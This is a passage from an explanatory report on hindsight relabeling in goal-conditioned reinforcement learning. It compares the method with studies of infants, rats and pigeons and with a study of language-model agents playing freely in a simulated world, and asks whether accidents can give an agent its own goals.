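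Before training, all the codes are nearly the same, so every state has a high resemblance to the goal, say 0.9. The agent explores the room on its left, and the critic has to learn to tell the states there apart. The part their codes share with the goal's code doesn't help with this. Because the codes have a fixed length, training replaces the shared part with something more useful, and their resemblance to the goal's code falls to, say, 0.1.

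An action that keeps the agent in the left room now scores 0.1. An action that half the time takes it to the unexplored room on the right, and otherwise leaves it in the left room, scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, so the agent goes right. If the goal isn't there either, that room's resemblance to the goal also falls. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes one of the states that follow the actions on its route. The codes along that route then become more like the goal's, so the agent takes the same route again.

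Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by changing the codes. When they gave a patch of floor in a four-room maze the same code as the goal, the agent visited it much more often, making detours to it even on successful trips to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite code, the agent avoided the room and found another route. In a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agent most often visited the states least like the goal before it first solved the puzzle, and those most like the goal afterwards.

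The puzzle experiment used a table of codes, so the effect doesn't require a neural network. But it does seem to require short codes that many comparisons share. When the researchers stored a separate similarity for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

The mathematical argument covers a simplified case in which the goal's code stays fixed and the agent explores a region that doesn't contain the goal. It doesn't guarantee how long the search will take. In 2024, Liu and colleagues got a conflicting result when they commanded an agent to go to an impossible point in a maze. The agent seemed to head for it, got stuck and saw little of the maze. In the 2025 experiments, an agent whose goal was a random code worked its way through all four rooms. The results might differ because the random code was fixed, whereas a network can change the code of an impossible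 goal as it learns about places nearby.

Very long tasks still seem to need intermediate goals. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents to stack up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. With eight cubes, agents that always pursued the finished tower or used a fixed number of intermediate goals made little progress. Agents that adjusted the number of intermediate goals to the remaining difficulty did best.

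The method treats each code as a point on a sphere and places waypoints along an arc from the current state to the goal. In the simplest case, if the state and goal are 90° apart, two waypoints would lie at 30° and 60°. The full method also uses a learned rotation, because getting from one state to another may be harder than getting back. The program uses the same codes to estimate how many waypoints are needed, then commands the furthest one that is reachable according to the critic. This is the same compromise as in HGG, except that the agent learns what counts as close instead of using a hand-written distance.

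Park and colleagues repeated the single-goal test in two mazes, with the goal at the farthest location. Their method did better than plain contrastive learning, and HER never succeeded.

### A language model with no task

In the single-goal experiments, a person still chose the goal. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave an agent neither a goal nor a formula for picking one. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Thirteen copies each spent 30 hours there. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the agent's working context, but kept the notes the agent had written.

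The agents built towers, climbed the hills, laid out stars and letters on the ground, and bowled with the rock. They also turned accidents into techniques. One agent threw the rock and found that the impact created new cubes. It threw the rock several more times to check, recorded the method in its notes, and later used 31 cubes to spell its name. Six agents discovered that a throw in mid-jump goes much higher, which the researchers hadn't known was possible in their simulator.

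The agents had no task, but they did have instructions. A file described the agent with phrases such as "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers introduced the hourly resets because agents without them became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. So the experiment doesn't show that a language model left entirely alone would keep finding things to do.

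The wording can't account for everything, because models given the same instructions behaved differently. Another language model rated the runs for signs of play, such as invented rules and make-believe, and gave Opus 4.7 about five times the total score of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The rest of the selection rule presumably comes from what the model learned from human text and later training. That would explain why the agents chose bowling, basketball and the constellation Orion. Cloos and colleagues describe the behavior but don't identify the mechanism.

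The researchers then gave these agents specific tasks and compared them with new copies that had never seen the island. Within an hour, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-cube towers, as did two of the 13 new ones. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, while the new ones averaged 3.5. The experienced agents' networks hadn't changed, so their advantage came from their notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two.

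This shows that the agents learned something useful from what they chose to do, but not that they learned it because they chose for themselves. A fairer test would include agents that spent the same 30 hours on assigned tasks.

The notes could also narrow what an agent tried. One agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and it never got onto one during its 30 hours or in the tests. It spent most of its time arranging objects on the ground, and drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

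## How infants and animals turn accidents into aims

An agent that keeps no record of what its movements do can't set out to repeat them. In the chapter on the will in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James argues that people likewise can will a movement only after it has happened involuntarily and left a memory. Later psychologists proposed several accounts of how such accidents become aims, and tested some of them on infants, rats and pigeons.

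### Movements that nobody planned

James was once standing at a railroad station with a small child when an express train thundered past. The child turned pale, burst out crying and ran to him. James had no doubt that the boy was almost as astonished by his own behavior as by the train.

In James's view, an act is voluntary only if the person foresees it, and nobody can foresee a movement they have never made. A movement must therefore first happen at random, by reflex or through emotion. Once it has left an image in memory, the person can desire it, make it an aim and deliberately will it.

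The image consists of the movement's effects. Some effects are *resident*, arising in the moving part, such as the stretching of the skin around a joint. Others are *remote*, such as the sight of the hand or the sound of the voice. James held that the memory of these effects sets off the movement, with nothing else needed in between. This is the core of *ideomotor theory*. In the modern version that Janczyk and Kunde (2014) describe, people can access their motor actions only by recalling how those actions feel, look or sound.

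James supported this with reports of patients who had lost the feeling in their limbs. One man could bring his hands together with his eyes open, but with his eyes closed they met only by chance. Such cases show that people need sensations to steer a movement already under way, but they are weaker evidence that a remembered sensation starts it.

With practice, the cue can become more remote. A beginner thinks about the position of the gun, while a marksman thinks only about the exact position of the target. A trained goal-conditioned policy works similarly.

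James's argument gives a condition for willing a movement but doesn't explain why we would want to make it. He also says that we merely wish for something if we sense that we can't attain it, and will it if we believe it is in our power. An accident can give us that belief and so turn wishing into willing, but the desire has to come from somewhere else.

James applied the condition only to movements of the body, which he thought were the only ends that willing brings about directly. A person can therefore walk to an unfamiliar house using familiar steps. This makes the condition less strict than it sounds when compared with HER, which can train an agent to reach rows of bits it has never visited.

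### Repeating a chance result

In *The Origins of Intelligence in Children* (1936), Jean Piaget described how infants repeat accidents, based largely on observations of his own three children. In what he called a *circular reaction*, an infant does something, an interesting result follows by chance, and the infant repeats the action to get the same result. In the first months, the result involves the infant's own body, as when a hand happens to reach the mouth and the infant learns to suck the thumb. From about four months, infants also repeat effects on objects, such as the noise a rattle makes when shaken. Around the end of the first year, they start to vary the action to see how the result changes, for example by dropping a toy from different heights.

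Piaget did not think that repeating a chance result was enough for a fully intentional act, though such repetition sounds like the claim about flailing. The infant discovers the result first and then tries to keep it going, so the aim comes after the means. He saw the first clear cases of intention at around eight months, when infants want something they can't get at once and use another action to reach it. His son Laurent, at seven and a half months, hit his father's hand aside to get at a box of matches behind it. That requires the infant to keep a goal in mind while doing something else, which comes close to what this report calls drive.

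Edward Thorndike had already offered an explanation of repetition that doesn't involve aims. He shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats clawed and bit at everything until they made the right movement by accident. Over many trials, they gradually stopped making the useless movements and escaped faster. Thorndike's *law of effect*, which he set out in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), holds that an act becomes more firmly connected to a situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less firmly connected if discomfort does.

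On this account, the cat doesn't need to remember what the loop does. Satisfaction strengthens the link between being in the box and pulling the loop, and then has no further role. An ordinary Q-value has the same limitation, because it combines everything that followed an action into a single number without recording which outcome earned the reward.

The law of effect also differs from HER on accidents that bring no satisfaction. A cat that knocks over a water bowl while trying to escape gets no satisfaction from it, so the law does not predict that the cat will learn to knock over bowls. An agent trained with HER could learn the skill from that one episode, provided that its achieved-goal map included the bowl, but HER would give it no reason to use the skill.

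### A foot tied to a mobile

The best-known experiments on how infants discover their effects on the world began at home. As Sen and Gredebäck (2021) recount in *Making the World Behave*, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier was trying to study for an exam while her six-week-old son kept crying. She tied the belt of her dress to his foot and to the mobile above his crib, so the mobile moved whenever he kicked. He kicked more while the belt was connected and stopped when it wasn't.

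Rovee and Rovee published the first experiment in 1969. In the later standard version, a ribbon runs from the infant's ankle to an empty stand for three minutes to give a baseline. The researchers then tie the ribbon to the mobile for nine minutes and move it back to the empty stand for another three. Infants of two to three months doubled or tripled their kicking within a few minutes of being connected to the mobile. One reviewer told Rovee-Collier that the data were wonderful but unbelievable, because Piaget had said that babies couldn't do this.

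Piaget had seen something similar in his son Laurent, who at two months moved his arms vigorously while they were attached to toys above his crib. Piaget took this for an expression of joy. Two kinds of control are evidence against joy as the explanation for kicking in the mobile experiments. In one, the mobile moves roughly as often as when infants control it, but independently of their kicks, and they kick less. In the other, researchers switch the ribbon from one leg to the other. Kicking then increases in the newly connected leg and declines in the old one, whereas a joyful infant would presumably kick with both.

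The evidence for this effect is weaker than its long history suggests. Researchers usually count an infant as having learned only if the kicking rate exceeds 1.5 times the baseline for two minutes in a row, and they often exclude infants who don't meet this standard. Sen and Gredebäck cite a meta-analysis in which 15% of infants were excluded, and some individual studies excluded between a quarter and a half. Leaving out the infants who didn't kick more makes the average increase look larger, and the same kind of selection causes hindsight bias in HER. In the early studies, experimenters also counted kicks by eye and moved the mobile by hand in the control condition, which could have introduced unintended bias.

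*6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) notes that the method seems less robust in the laboratory than in infants' homes. Studies also disagree about whether infants begin to single out the connected limb at three or four months. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) says the result appears reliable by five to six months. Infants of that age move the connected limb more than the others within the first minute.

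### A sudden discovery

Rovee-Collier explained the kicking as ordinary reinforcement, in line with the law of effect. The sight of the moving mobile rewards the kick, so the infant kicks more. Kelso (2016) proposed instead that the infant suddenly realizes it can make things happen, and that agency begins at that moment.

Kelso's account relies on positive feedback. A spontaneous kick moves the mobile, seeing it move leads the infant to kick harder, and the harder kicks move the mobile more. At some point, the infant and the mobile jump from being loosely coordinated to moving vigorously and in step. Physicists call such a jump a *phase transition*, as when water freezes. Kelso and Fuchs (2016) express this idea in equations in *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement*, and their model produces such a jump.

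However, nothing in the equations represents the infant realizing anything. Spisak and colleagues point out that the model explains the infant's behavior without reward, prediction or detecting any relationship between kick and mobile. A sudden jump in such a model is compatible with a sudden insight but doesn't require one.

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) looked for the jump in real infants. They used infrared cameras to track the mobile and the feet of 16 infants, aged three to four months, 100 times a second. Each session had four phases. The mobile first hung still, and then an experimenter made it turn, taking care not to follow the infant's movements. Next, ribbons connected one foot to a sensor that controlled a motor, so that bigger movements turned the mobile faster. Finally, the researchers untied the ribbons and the mobile hung still again.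 The connected phase lasted up to six minutes and the others up to two.

On average, the connected foot moved these distances per minute:

| Phase | Movement of the foot |
|---|---|
| Mobile still, before connection | About 9.2 m |
| Experimenter turns the mobile | 6.07 m |
| First minute of connection | 6.42 m |
| Most active minute of connection | 10.12 m |
| Mobile still, after disconnection | 10.30 m |

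The top figure is an estimate, based on the researchers' statement that movement fell by 34% when the experimenter turned the mobile.

Sloan and colleagues see two problems for the reinforcement account. Infants moved less when the mobile started turning, which seems odd if a turning mobile is a reward. They also kept moving after the mobile was disconnected and the reward was gone. The researchers take this as a sign that the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to get the connection back.

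Neither argument is decisive. Reinforcement theory doesn't predict that a reward will cause kicking when it comes whether or not the infant kicks. An infant may well stop moving to look at something it enjoys, just as a rat stops pressing a lever to eat. The initial stillness is at least as hard to explain by positive feedback, which in its simplest form predicts that a moving mobile will make the infant move more.

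There is also a simpler explanation for the movement after disconnection, which is that the infants may just have stopped pausing to look at the mobile. It was motionless both before connection and after disconnection, and if the estimate of 9.2 m is about right, the infants moved only slightly more in the later phase. The comparison between the first minute of connection and the most active one is also biased, because the researchers chose the latter for having the most movement.

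Individual infants sped up at different times. One boy, infant 104, nearly doubled his rate of movement at about 95 seconds, while infant 120 was still speeding up gradually six minutes in. Traditional scoring would not have distinguished the two. The infants who increased their activity enough to count as learners fell into three groups, depending on whether their biggest acceleration came early, midway or late. The early group increased the most. The study had only 16 infants, so these groups must be very small.

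Sloan and colleagues also looked for the growing fluctuations that normally precede a phase transition. Some infants showed them, but in others the fluctuations shrank. The researchers read a fall in variability as better control and a rise as exploration or play. Because either pattern can fit their account, these results are a weak test of it.

They give more weight to the pauses. In the connected phase, infants typically moved for about three seconds and then stopped for two or three. The pauses are informative because an infant who never stopped kicking could not tell whether something else was turning the mobile. Chuck and colleagues answer the same question for air hockey with a model of how the puck moves without the paddle. But infants already tended to freeze when the experimenter turned the mobile. If their own kicks turn it, the same reaction makes them alternate between moving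 and stopping, whether or not they are testing anything.

### Three ways to get more kicking

In 2018, Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues showed that an increase in kicking is weak evidence that an infant represents cause and effect or makes predictions. They simulated a "babybot" with four limbs, each of which had three possible positions and could move up, move down or hold still. When an effect followed a movement, the babybot repeated that movement. Its connected limb became more active, much as an infant's does, even though it had no representation of cause and effect and made no predictions.

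The babybot didn't move even more when its movements stopped having an effect. Psychologists call such an increase an *extinction burst*. People do the same when they jab repeatedly at an elevator button that has stopped working. A burst suggests that the learner expected the effect. The infants studied by Sloan and colleagues, on average, simply kept moving at the same rate, which is weaker evidence of expectation because a strengthened response also takes time to fade.

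Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius, in *From Movement to Action*, looked for the burst in infants aged 3 to 4.5 months. For three and a half minutes, a picture of a mobile wiggled and played a sound when the infants moved an arm. After that, the picture stayed still. The researchers also recorded brain activity to look for a *mismatch negativity*, a dip in the electrical signal that tends to follow a violated expectation. Of the 65 infants invited, 36 completed the phase in which their movements controlled the picture, and 22 provided enough brain data.

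The infants moved more while they had control, as expected, but on average they showed neither the burst of movement after the effect stopped nor the dip in brain response. The researchers then divided the infants by the shape of their brain responses. Those who showed the dip had moved the connected arm more than the other arm, and they had a clearer burst in that arm after the effect stopped. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their movement had increased while they had control. Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius conclude that only some infants of this age predict the effects of what they do. Since they divided an already small sample after finding neither the burst nor the dip on average, the result needs repeating with more infants.

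Spisak and colleagues built a third kind of model, which is driven by prediction errors. A small neural network sends out 600 "muscle commands", most of which affect only one limb or none, and predicts what the mobile will do. The model becomes more likely to repeat a command if the prediction was wrong, and less likely if it was right. It has no rewards, but it comes to favor the connected limb, though only when the mobile depends on the model's movements. It also sometimes produces a burst of movement after the limb is disconnected.

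So reinforcement, physical coupling and a preference for surprising outcomes can each produce the same increase in kicking. The mobile isn't an aim in any of the three models. Even in Sloan and colleagues' data, more movement doesn't always go with discovery. In Scientific American's *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?* (2024), Sloan and Kelso mention a girl who doubled her activity but showed no other sign of having discovered what she could do.

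### Tones nobody asked for

There is better evidence in adults that an unsought effect can later prompt the action that produced it. Elsner and Hommel (2001), in *Effect anticipation and action control*, proposed that this happens in two stages. People first make movements more or less at random and associate them with whatever follows. Later, because the association works in both directions, activating the idea of the effect activates the movement.

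They tested this in four experiments. In the first part of each, participants pressed a left or a right key, and one key produced a high tone and the other a low tone. The tones were irrelevant to the task. In the second part, participants responded to a tone by pressing a key. When the instructions assigned a key to each tone, people were faster if the assigned key was the one that had produced that tone in the first part. When they could choose either key, they tended to pick the one that had produced the tone.

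This closely resembles learning from relabeled episodes. A participant who presses the left key and hears a low tone has an example of how to make a low tone, although nobody asked them to make one. When the low tone later serves as a cue, the participant is more likely to press the left key, much as a policy trained by GCSL would be.

But a tone can prompt a key press without the person wanting to hear it. Paelecke and Kunde (2007) distinguish two ways an effect can become active in a person's mind. It can come from outside, as when Elsner and Hommel played the tone, or from within, as when someone thinks of the sound they are about to make. Only the second fits James's account of willing.

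Experiments on *response–effect compatibility* provide evidence for that kind. Janczyk and Kunde report that people press a left key faster when they know a light will then appear on the left than when they know it will appear on the right. The light hasn't appeared yet when they choose, so only their expectation of it can affect their speed.

Hoffmann, Lenhard and colleagues (2009) asked what people link an effect to when they learn that an action causes it. Someone who presses the right key with the right hand and hears a high tone could link the tone to the movement of the right hand or to the right key as a target. Between learning and testing, the researchers changed which hand pressed which key for half of the participants. In the reaction-time test, the link with the key took precedence, though overall the results suggest that people learn both. HER, by contrast, stores an action as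 the command the agent sent to its motors.

### Spoiling the food

A rat that presses a lever for food could be acting to get the food, or it could be pressing out of a habit that food has strengthened. The behavior is the same in both cases as long as the food remains appealing. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson distinguished the two with a procedure now known as *outcome devaluation*.

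The researchers gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. Pressing a lever produced one kind, while the other arrived whatever the rats did. Then, away from the lever, they made one kind unappealing by injecting the rats with a drug that made them ill after they ate those pellets. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food.

If pressing was a habit, it should not matter which food the rats had come to dislike, because the link between the lever and the response had not changed. If the rats were pressing for a particular food, those that now disliked it should press less than those that disliked the other food, and they did. The test had to be run without food. If pressing had still produced the pellets they disliked, the rats could have learned that pressing was now unpleasant, and the law of effect could have explained the decline.

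The result shows that the rats had learned which food the lever produced, and that their pressing depended on how much they wanted that food at the moment. More training can change this. In a follow-up the next year, Adams found that rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing for the spoiled food, while rats that had made 100 did not. An action can therefore begin as a way to get something and become a habit.

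The test is hard to run on three-month-old infants, since a researcher has to make one outcome lose its value without affecting another. Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) tried it with children between one and four years old, who touched a screen to see cartoon clips. After repeated viewing had made one set of clips boring, the older children made fewer of the touches that produced it, but the youngest, who were under about two, did not. This means that kicking alone isn't enough to show that an infant has an aim, though it doesn't prove that the infant has none, because young children might fail such a test for other reasons.

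A goal-conditioned policy handles part of the test easily. If the program switches the commanded goal, a well-trained policy changes its behavior at once, without any new experience of the old outcome. An agent with ordinary Q-values would have to experience the worse reward before changing. In the two-action example, the agent that ended up taking action a whatever the command would fail. But even a policy that passes needs someone to withdraw the command, whereas the rats stopped on their own because the food had made them ill.

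### Food that comes anyway

B. F. Skinner's *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948) showed what might happen when an outcome follows an action only by coincidence. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct routine. One turned counterclockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner argued that the food reinforced whatever each bird happened to be doing when it arrived. The bird would then repeat that action more often, so food would arrive during it more often.

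Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what the birds did from second to second. Soon after a feeding, the birds did various things, such as turning or moving along the wall. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them settled into pecking. Birds that had to peck for their food showed much the same sequence.

Skinner's account predicts that different accidents will produce different habits, so it doesn't explain why nearly all the birds ended up pecking. It also predicts that the habit will be whatever the bird was doing when the food came. Early in training, the birds were usually near the feeder with their heads in or toward it, and pecking replaced this even though food had followed pecking less often. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular feeding brings out behavior that pigeons already have for getting food, instead of strengthening movements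 at random.

A pigeon has strong tendencies that connect food with pecking, whereas HER has no such tendencies. This matters for the claim about flailing because these tendencies limit which accidents an animal will repeat.

The original idea still describes a real risk for a learner. The air hockey agent that gets credit for a puck it never hit is like Skinner's pigeon, which was fed regardless of what it did.

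### What infants and animals share with HER

The evidence for a parallel between these cases and HER depends on which step of the algorithm one has in mind:

| Step | In HER | In infants and animals | Status of the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing what happened | The buffer keeps exact transitions | They remember which effects followed which acts | Direct evidence |
| Relabeling | The program swaps the commanded goal for an achieved one | No known equivalent | Analogy |
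| Getting from outcome to act | The policy takes the goal as an input | A tone prompts the key that produced it, and an expected light affects the speed of a press | Direct evidence in adults, disputed in young infants |
| Making the outcome worth repeating | Nothing in relabeling does this | The current value of food does it for rats, and reward, control or surprise might do it for infants | No parallel |

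In the studies that Sen and Gredebäck review, three-month-olds who had trained with a mobile on successive days still kicked for it a week later. At first they could tell it from a new mobile, but four days after training they kicked just as much for a new one, apparently because they had forgotten the details of the original. In HER, by contrast, the network generalizes while the buffer keeps the details.

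Animals can also learn about outcomes they aren't seeking. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. When the researchers then put food there, the rats quickly did as well as others that had found food there from the start. They must have learned something about where the paths led before they had any reason to reach the end.

None of this is relabeling in the strict sense. An infant whose first kick jolts the mobile presumably had no goal for the mobile, so there was no earlier goal to replace. Elsner and Hommel's participants did have a task, but they seem to have learned the connection between their actions and the tones alongside it, without reinterpreting the task as an attempt to produce tones. HER has to replace the goal because its rewards depend on whether a particular goal was reached. A learner that associates acts with their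 effects has no goal to replace, so it has more in common with contrastive learning or Kaelbling's all-goals updating. Direct evidence for relabeling would have to come from people who miss one target, hit another and learn from the miss as if they had been aiming at the second.

For infants, the least settled question is what makes an outcome worth repeating. Rovee-Collier thought that gaining control over the mobile was rewarding in itself, beyond the pleasure of watching it. Infants also show signs of caring about the outcome. Those who had trained with a ten-toy mobile became fussy and cried when researchers replaced it with a two-toy one. They may have wanted the ten toys, or the change may only have violated an expectation.

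Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, argue that researchers should look for signs that infants control an effect, instead of just responding to it. In their study, infants aged 6 to 10 months could move their eyes across a screen to "scratch" away a plain surface and reveal the pictures underneath. Control is better evidence of an aim than a rise in activity, because the infant has to adjust the action to get a particular result.

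Infant 104 may have shown something similar at a younger age. After a short pause at 170 seconds, he switched to quick, forceful kicks that each turned the mobile about twice. An infant driven only by surprise should lose interest once the mobile becomes this predictable, but one who wants it to turn should keep kicking. His record ends about 45 seconds after the switch.

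## Does relabeling explain how an agent comes to have goals?

At the start of training, the robot arm in HER's pushing task can't push the box to a chosen spot. It knocks the box to other spots, and the program relabels these accidents as successes. Later, a person can choose one of those spots and the arm will push the box there, even though nobody demonstrated the movement or rewarded the arm for getting closer.

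This is the best argument for the view that relabeling turns accidents into goals. The outcome first happened without being an aim, and a representation of it now controls what the arm does. If the box slides off course, the arm corrects it, and if the command changes, the arm moves differently. With LEO, finding coal by luck even added coal to the possible commands. Anyone who thinks having a goal only means bringing about an outcome reliably in varied circumstances could say that nothing more is needed for the arm to have one.

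OpenAI is more guarded in its announcement of HER. It writes only of pretending to have wanted the outcome, and predicts that the learner will eventually achieve arbitrary goals, "including the goals that we really want to achieve". The people who set the task are the ones who really want those goals. Whether the agent ends up with a goal of its own depends on which of the four parts of having a goal one asks about.

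### Representation: a point in a given space

In the pushing task, the possible goals are points in space, all of them available before the arm first moves. When the box comes to rest, the achieved-goal map picks out one of these points. The accident therefore selects a goal from a given set rather than creating one.

One reply is that an agent can learn its goal space. Suppose a robot does this by training an autoencoder on camera images of a cup on a table. At first the cup is upright in every image, so the autoencoder can reconstruct the images without encoding the cup's orientation. Then the robot's arm knocks the cup over a few times. After further training on the new images, the encoding may vary with the cup's orientation, which would let the program set "cup on its side" as a goal.

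This reply is partly right, since the accident helped create a distinction that the goal space had lacked. But the encoder made the distinction, and relabeling only used it afterwards. The designer still chose the images and the objective that shaped the encoder's code.

A more radical view is that the goal comes first and determines how an agent divides up its experience. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of experience, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the agent ranks equally form a single *telic state*, from the Greek word for "end". The paper's example is a person planning a walk to the park. If the person only cares about arriving, all routes belong to the same telic state. If the person also wants coffee, the same routes divide into those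 that pass the café and those that don't.

HER's achieved-goal map also groups experiences, since it treats all states with the puck in one place as equivalent, whatever the arm is doing. But the designer fixes this grouping before the agent has any preferences. If Amir and colleagues are right about natural agents, the claim about flailing gets the order wrong, because preferences come before the grouping. Someone who is thirsty would classify a knocked-over cup as a spill, and someone who is playing would classify it as a noise, but an agent that cared about nothing would have no reason to classify the accident as one kind of outcome rather than another.

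There is good evidence that goals affect how brains represent things. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes an experiment in which monkeys judged either the color or the motion of dots on a screen. Activity in the prefrontal cortex differed between the two tasks, even though the dots were the same. In another experiment, people imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire, and their brain activity reflected how useful each object was for that purpose.

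However, people can notice outcomes that serve no goal they already have. Elsner and Hommel's participants learned which key produced which tone, although the tones were irrelevant to their task. So a learner can register an outcome before wanting it, as the claim about flailing requires.

### Competence, and whether it makes an agent

Relabeling does teach an agent to reach goals, as the bit-flipping problem and the robot-arm tasks showed. But the agent learns to reach only outcomes that resemble ones it has already reached, and luck can make it look more competent than it is.

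Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system has a goal only if its competence also has the right kind of history. On this account, an agent is a system that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to *instrumental value*. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and works to improve some form of feedback over whole episodes. A Q-learner is therefore an agent, because its updates pass credit for a late reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible. An image classifier's outputs have no effect on which image comes next, so it does not qualify.

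For Butlin, whether a system is an agent depends on its history, even if its behavior is identical to another system's. Suppose a second network learns to copy a trained Q-learner by supervised learning, that is, by training on the correct output for each input. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, but that the original remains one even if it never learns again. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Readers who find that absurd will want an account that depends more on what a system can do now.

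HER with Q-learning meets these conditions, but GCSL is a borderline case. Its policy learns to output a recorded action for each input, as in supervised learning. But the training does use information about consequences, because the recorded actions come from the policy's own episodes and each is labeled with a goal based on where it led. It is less clear that the training works to improve success, since imitation can make an agent worse at reaching its goals in random environments.

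If HER produces an agent in this sense, the goal that best fits its training history is "reach the goal you are given", because the training improves its success at whatever goal appears in its input. That goal stays the same in every episode and came from the designer, not from an accident.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes this minimal agency from a richer kind. Systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead might reasonably be said to act for reasons. HER's policy maps a state and a goal directly to an action, so it has at most minimal agency.

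### Selection: a policy that ranks nothing

The trained policy pursues whichever goal it is given and contains no ranking of the goals. Its Q-values don't provide one either, because they measure how quickly and reliably the agent can reach each goal, not how much the goal is worth. If the agent picked the goal with the highest Q-value, it would pick one that it has already achieved and can keep achieving by doing nothing. Such a goal has a value of 0, which is the maximum when every step on which the goal is unmet earns −1. The arm would therefore always choose the box's current position as its goal.

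Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a related difficulty with the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that all goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. A standard reward function can represent an agent's preferences only if they satisfy five conditions. One of these, *completeness*, requires that for any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. HER's rewards allow such comparisons for a single commanded goal, because arriving early is better than arriving late and both are better than never arriving. But they don't determine whether it is better for the box to be on the left or the right.

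OpenAI suggested extending HER to agents with two levels, where a higher-level policy sets goals for a lower-level one. If the higher level sets goal A and the lower level achieves B instead, the program could record B as the goal that was set. The higher level would then learn what happens when it sets B, but it would still need a reward of its own to learn to choose B over other goals.

Competence seems to affect goal selection more directly in people. Molinaro and Collins report that people tend to return to tasks they have succeeded at, and often reuse or recombine earlier goals. This suggests a more plausible version of the claim about flailing, in which a lucky success shows people that they can do something, making them more likely to choose it later. People also pick up goals by watching others, without needing an accident of their own.

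A designer could imitate this by commanding goals in proportion to how often the agent has achieved them, as long as the count excluded successes the agent did not cause, such as those in which the arm never touched the box.

### Drive: taking away the command

A goal-conditioned policy can't compute an action until something supplies a goal, which suggests that it has no drive. There are three serious objections to this conclusion.

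The first is that a command can become part of the agent. Suppose the program commands the same goal g₀ in every episode. The first layer of a typical policy network computes

W_s s + W_g g + b

where W_s and W_g are learned weights for the state and the goal, and b is a learned constant. Since g is always g₀, the product W_g g₀ never changes, and an engineer can add it to b and remove the goal input. The new network behaves exactly as before, but it now pursues g₀ without a command. So the presence or absence of a goal input is weak evidence about drive.

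This reply shows how an agent could get a lasting aim, but relabeling doesn't provide it. In the example, the designer chose g₀. For an accident to become a drive, the program would have to make a hindsight goal permanent. It would need a rule for which accidents to keep, and that rule would determine what the agent came to pursue.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, raises a similar problem about people. It is natural to think that we learn new *terminal goals*, the things we want for their own sake. But a learning process needs something to optimize, and a terminal goal was supposed to play that role. HER avoids this regress because its hindsight goals are never terminal. The training program's objective, which is to do well by the success test, stays the same throughout.

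The second reply is that an agent has drive if it chooses its own goals, as autotelic agents do. But drive also requires persistence. Suppose an agent selects goals by learning progress, and its success rate at pushing a box to a mark is 55% over its last 20 attempts. Then someone puts a wall in the way, and the next 20 attempts all fail. If the agent counts only gains as progress, it measures none and moves on to other goals. If it also counts declines, it measures a change of 0.55 and selects the pushing goal more often, until 20 further failures bring the change down to zero. The second agent looks more determined, but its persistence comes from how its formula treats a decline, and neither formula represents how much it matters where the box ends up.

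The third reply is that biological drives are also built in. Evolution gave animals hunger and thirst, so it seems unfair to discount a robot's goals because an engineer supplied them. This is right, but because the drives are built in, relabeling didn't produce them in either case.

Hunger also differs from a command. Molinaro and Collins describe *homeostatic* reinforcement learning, in which the reward for eating is how much closer it brings the body to a set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20. If energy is at 60, the meal reduces the gap from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If energy is already at 100, the meal opens a gap of 20, so the reward is −20. HER's reward for "reach the food" would be 0 on arrival in both cases.

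An engineer could give a robot a similar rule for its battery. If the robot rolled onto its charger by accident, relabeling could teach it how to get back there, and the battery rule would determine when it went. Relabeling would give the robot skills for serving a drive it already had.

An accident might also reveal that an outcome is worth having. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals in people are evidence about an underlying value, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. On this view, a child who accidentally shakes a rattle and enjoys the sound learns something about what is good as well as how to produce it. HER's relabeled rewards can't provide this kind of evidence, because they mark every outcome as a success just because it happened.

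### Whose standard of success?

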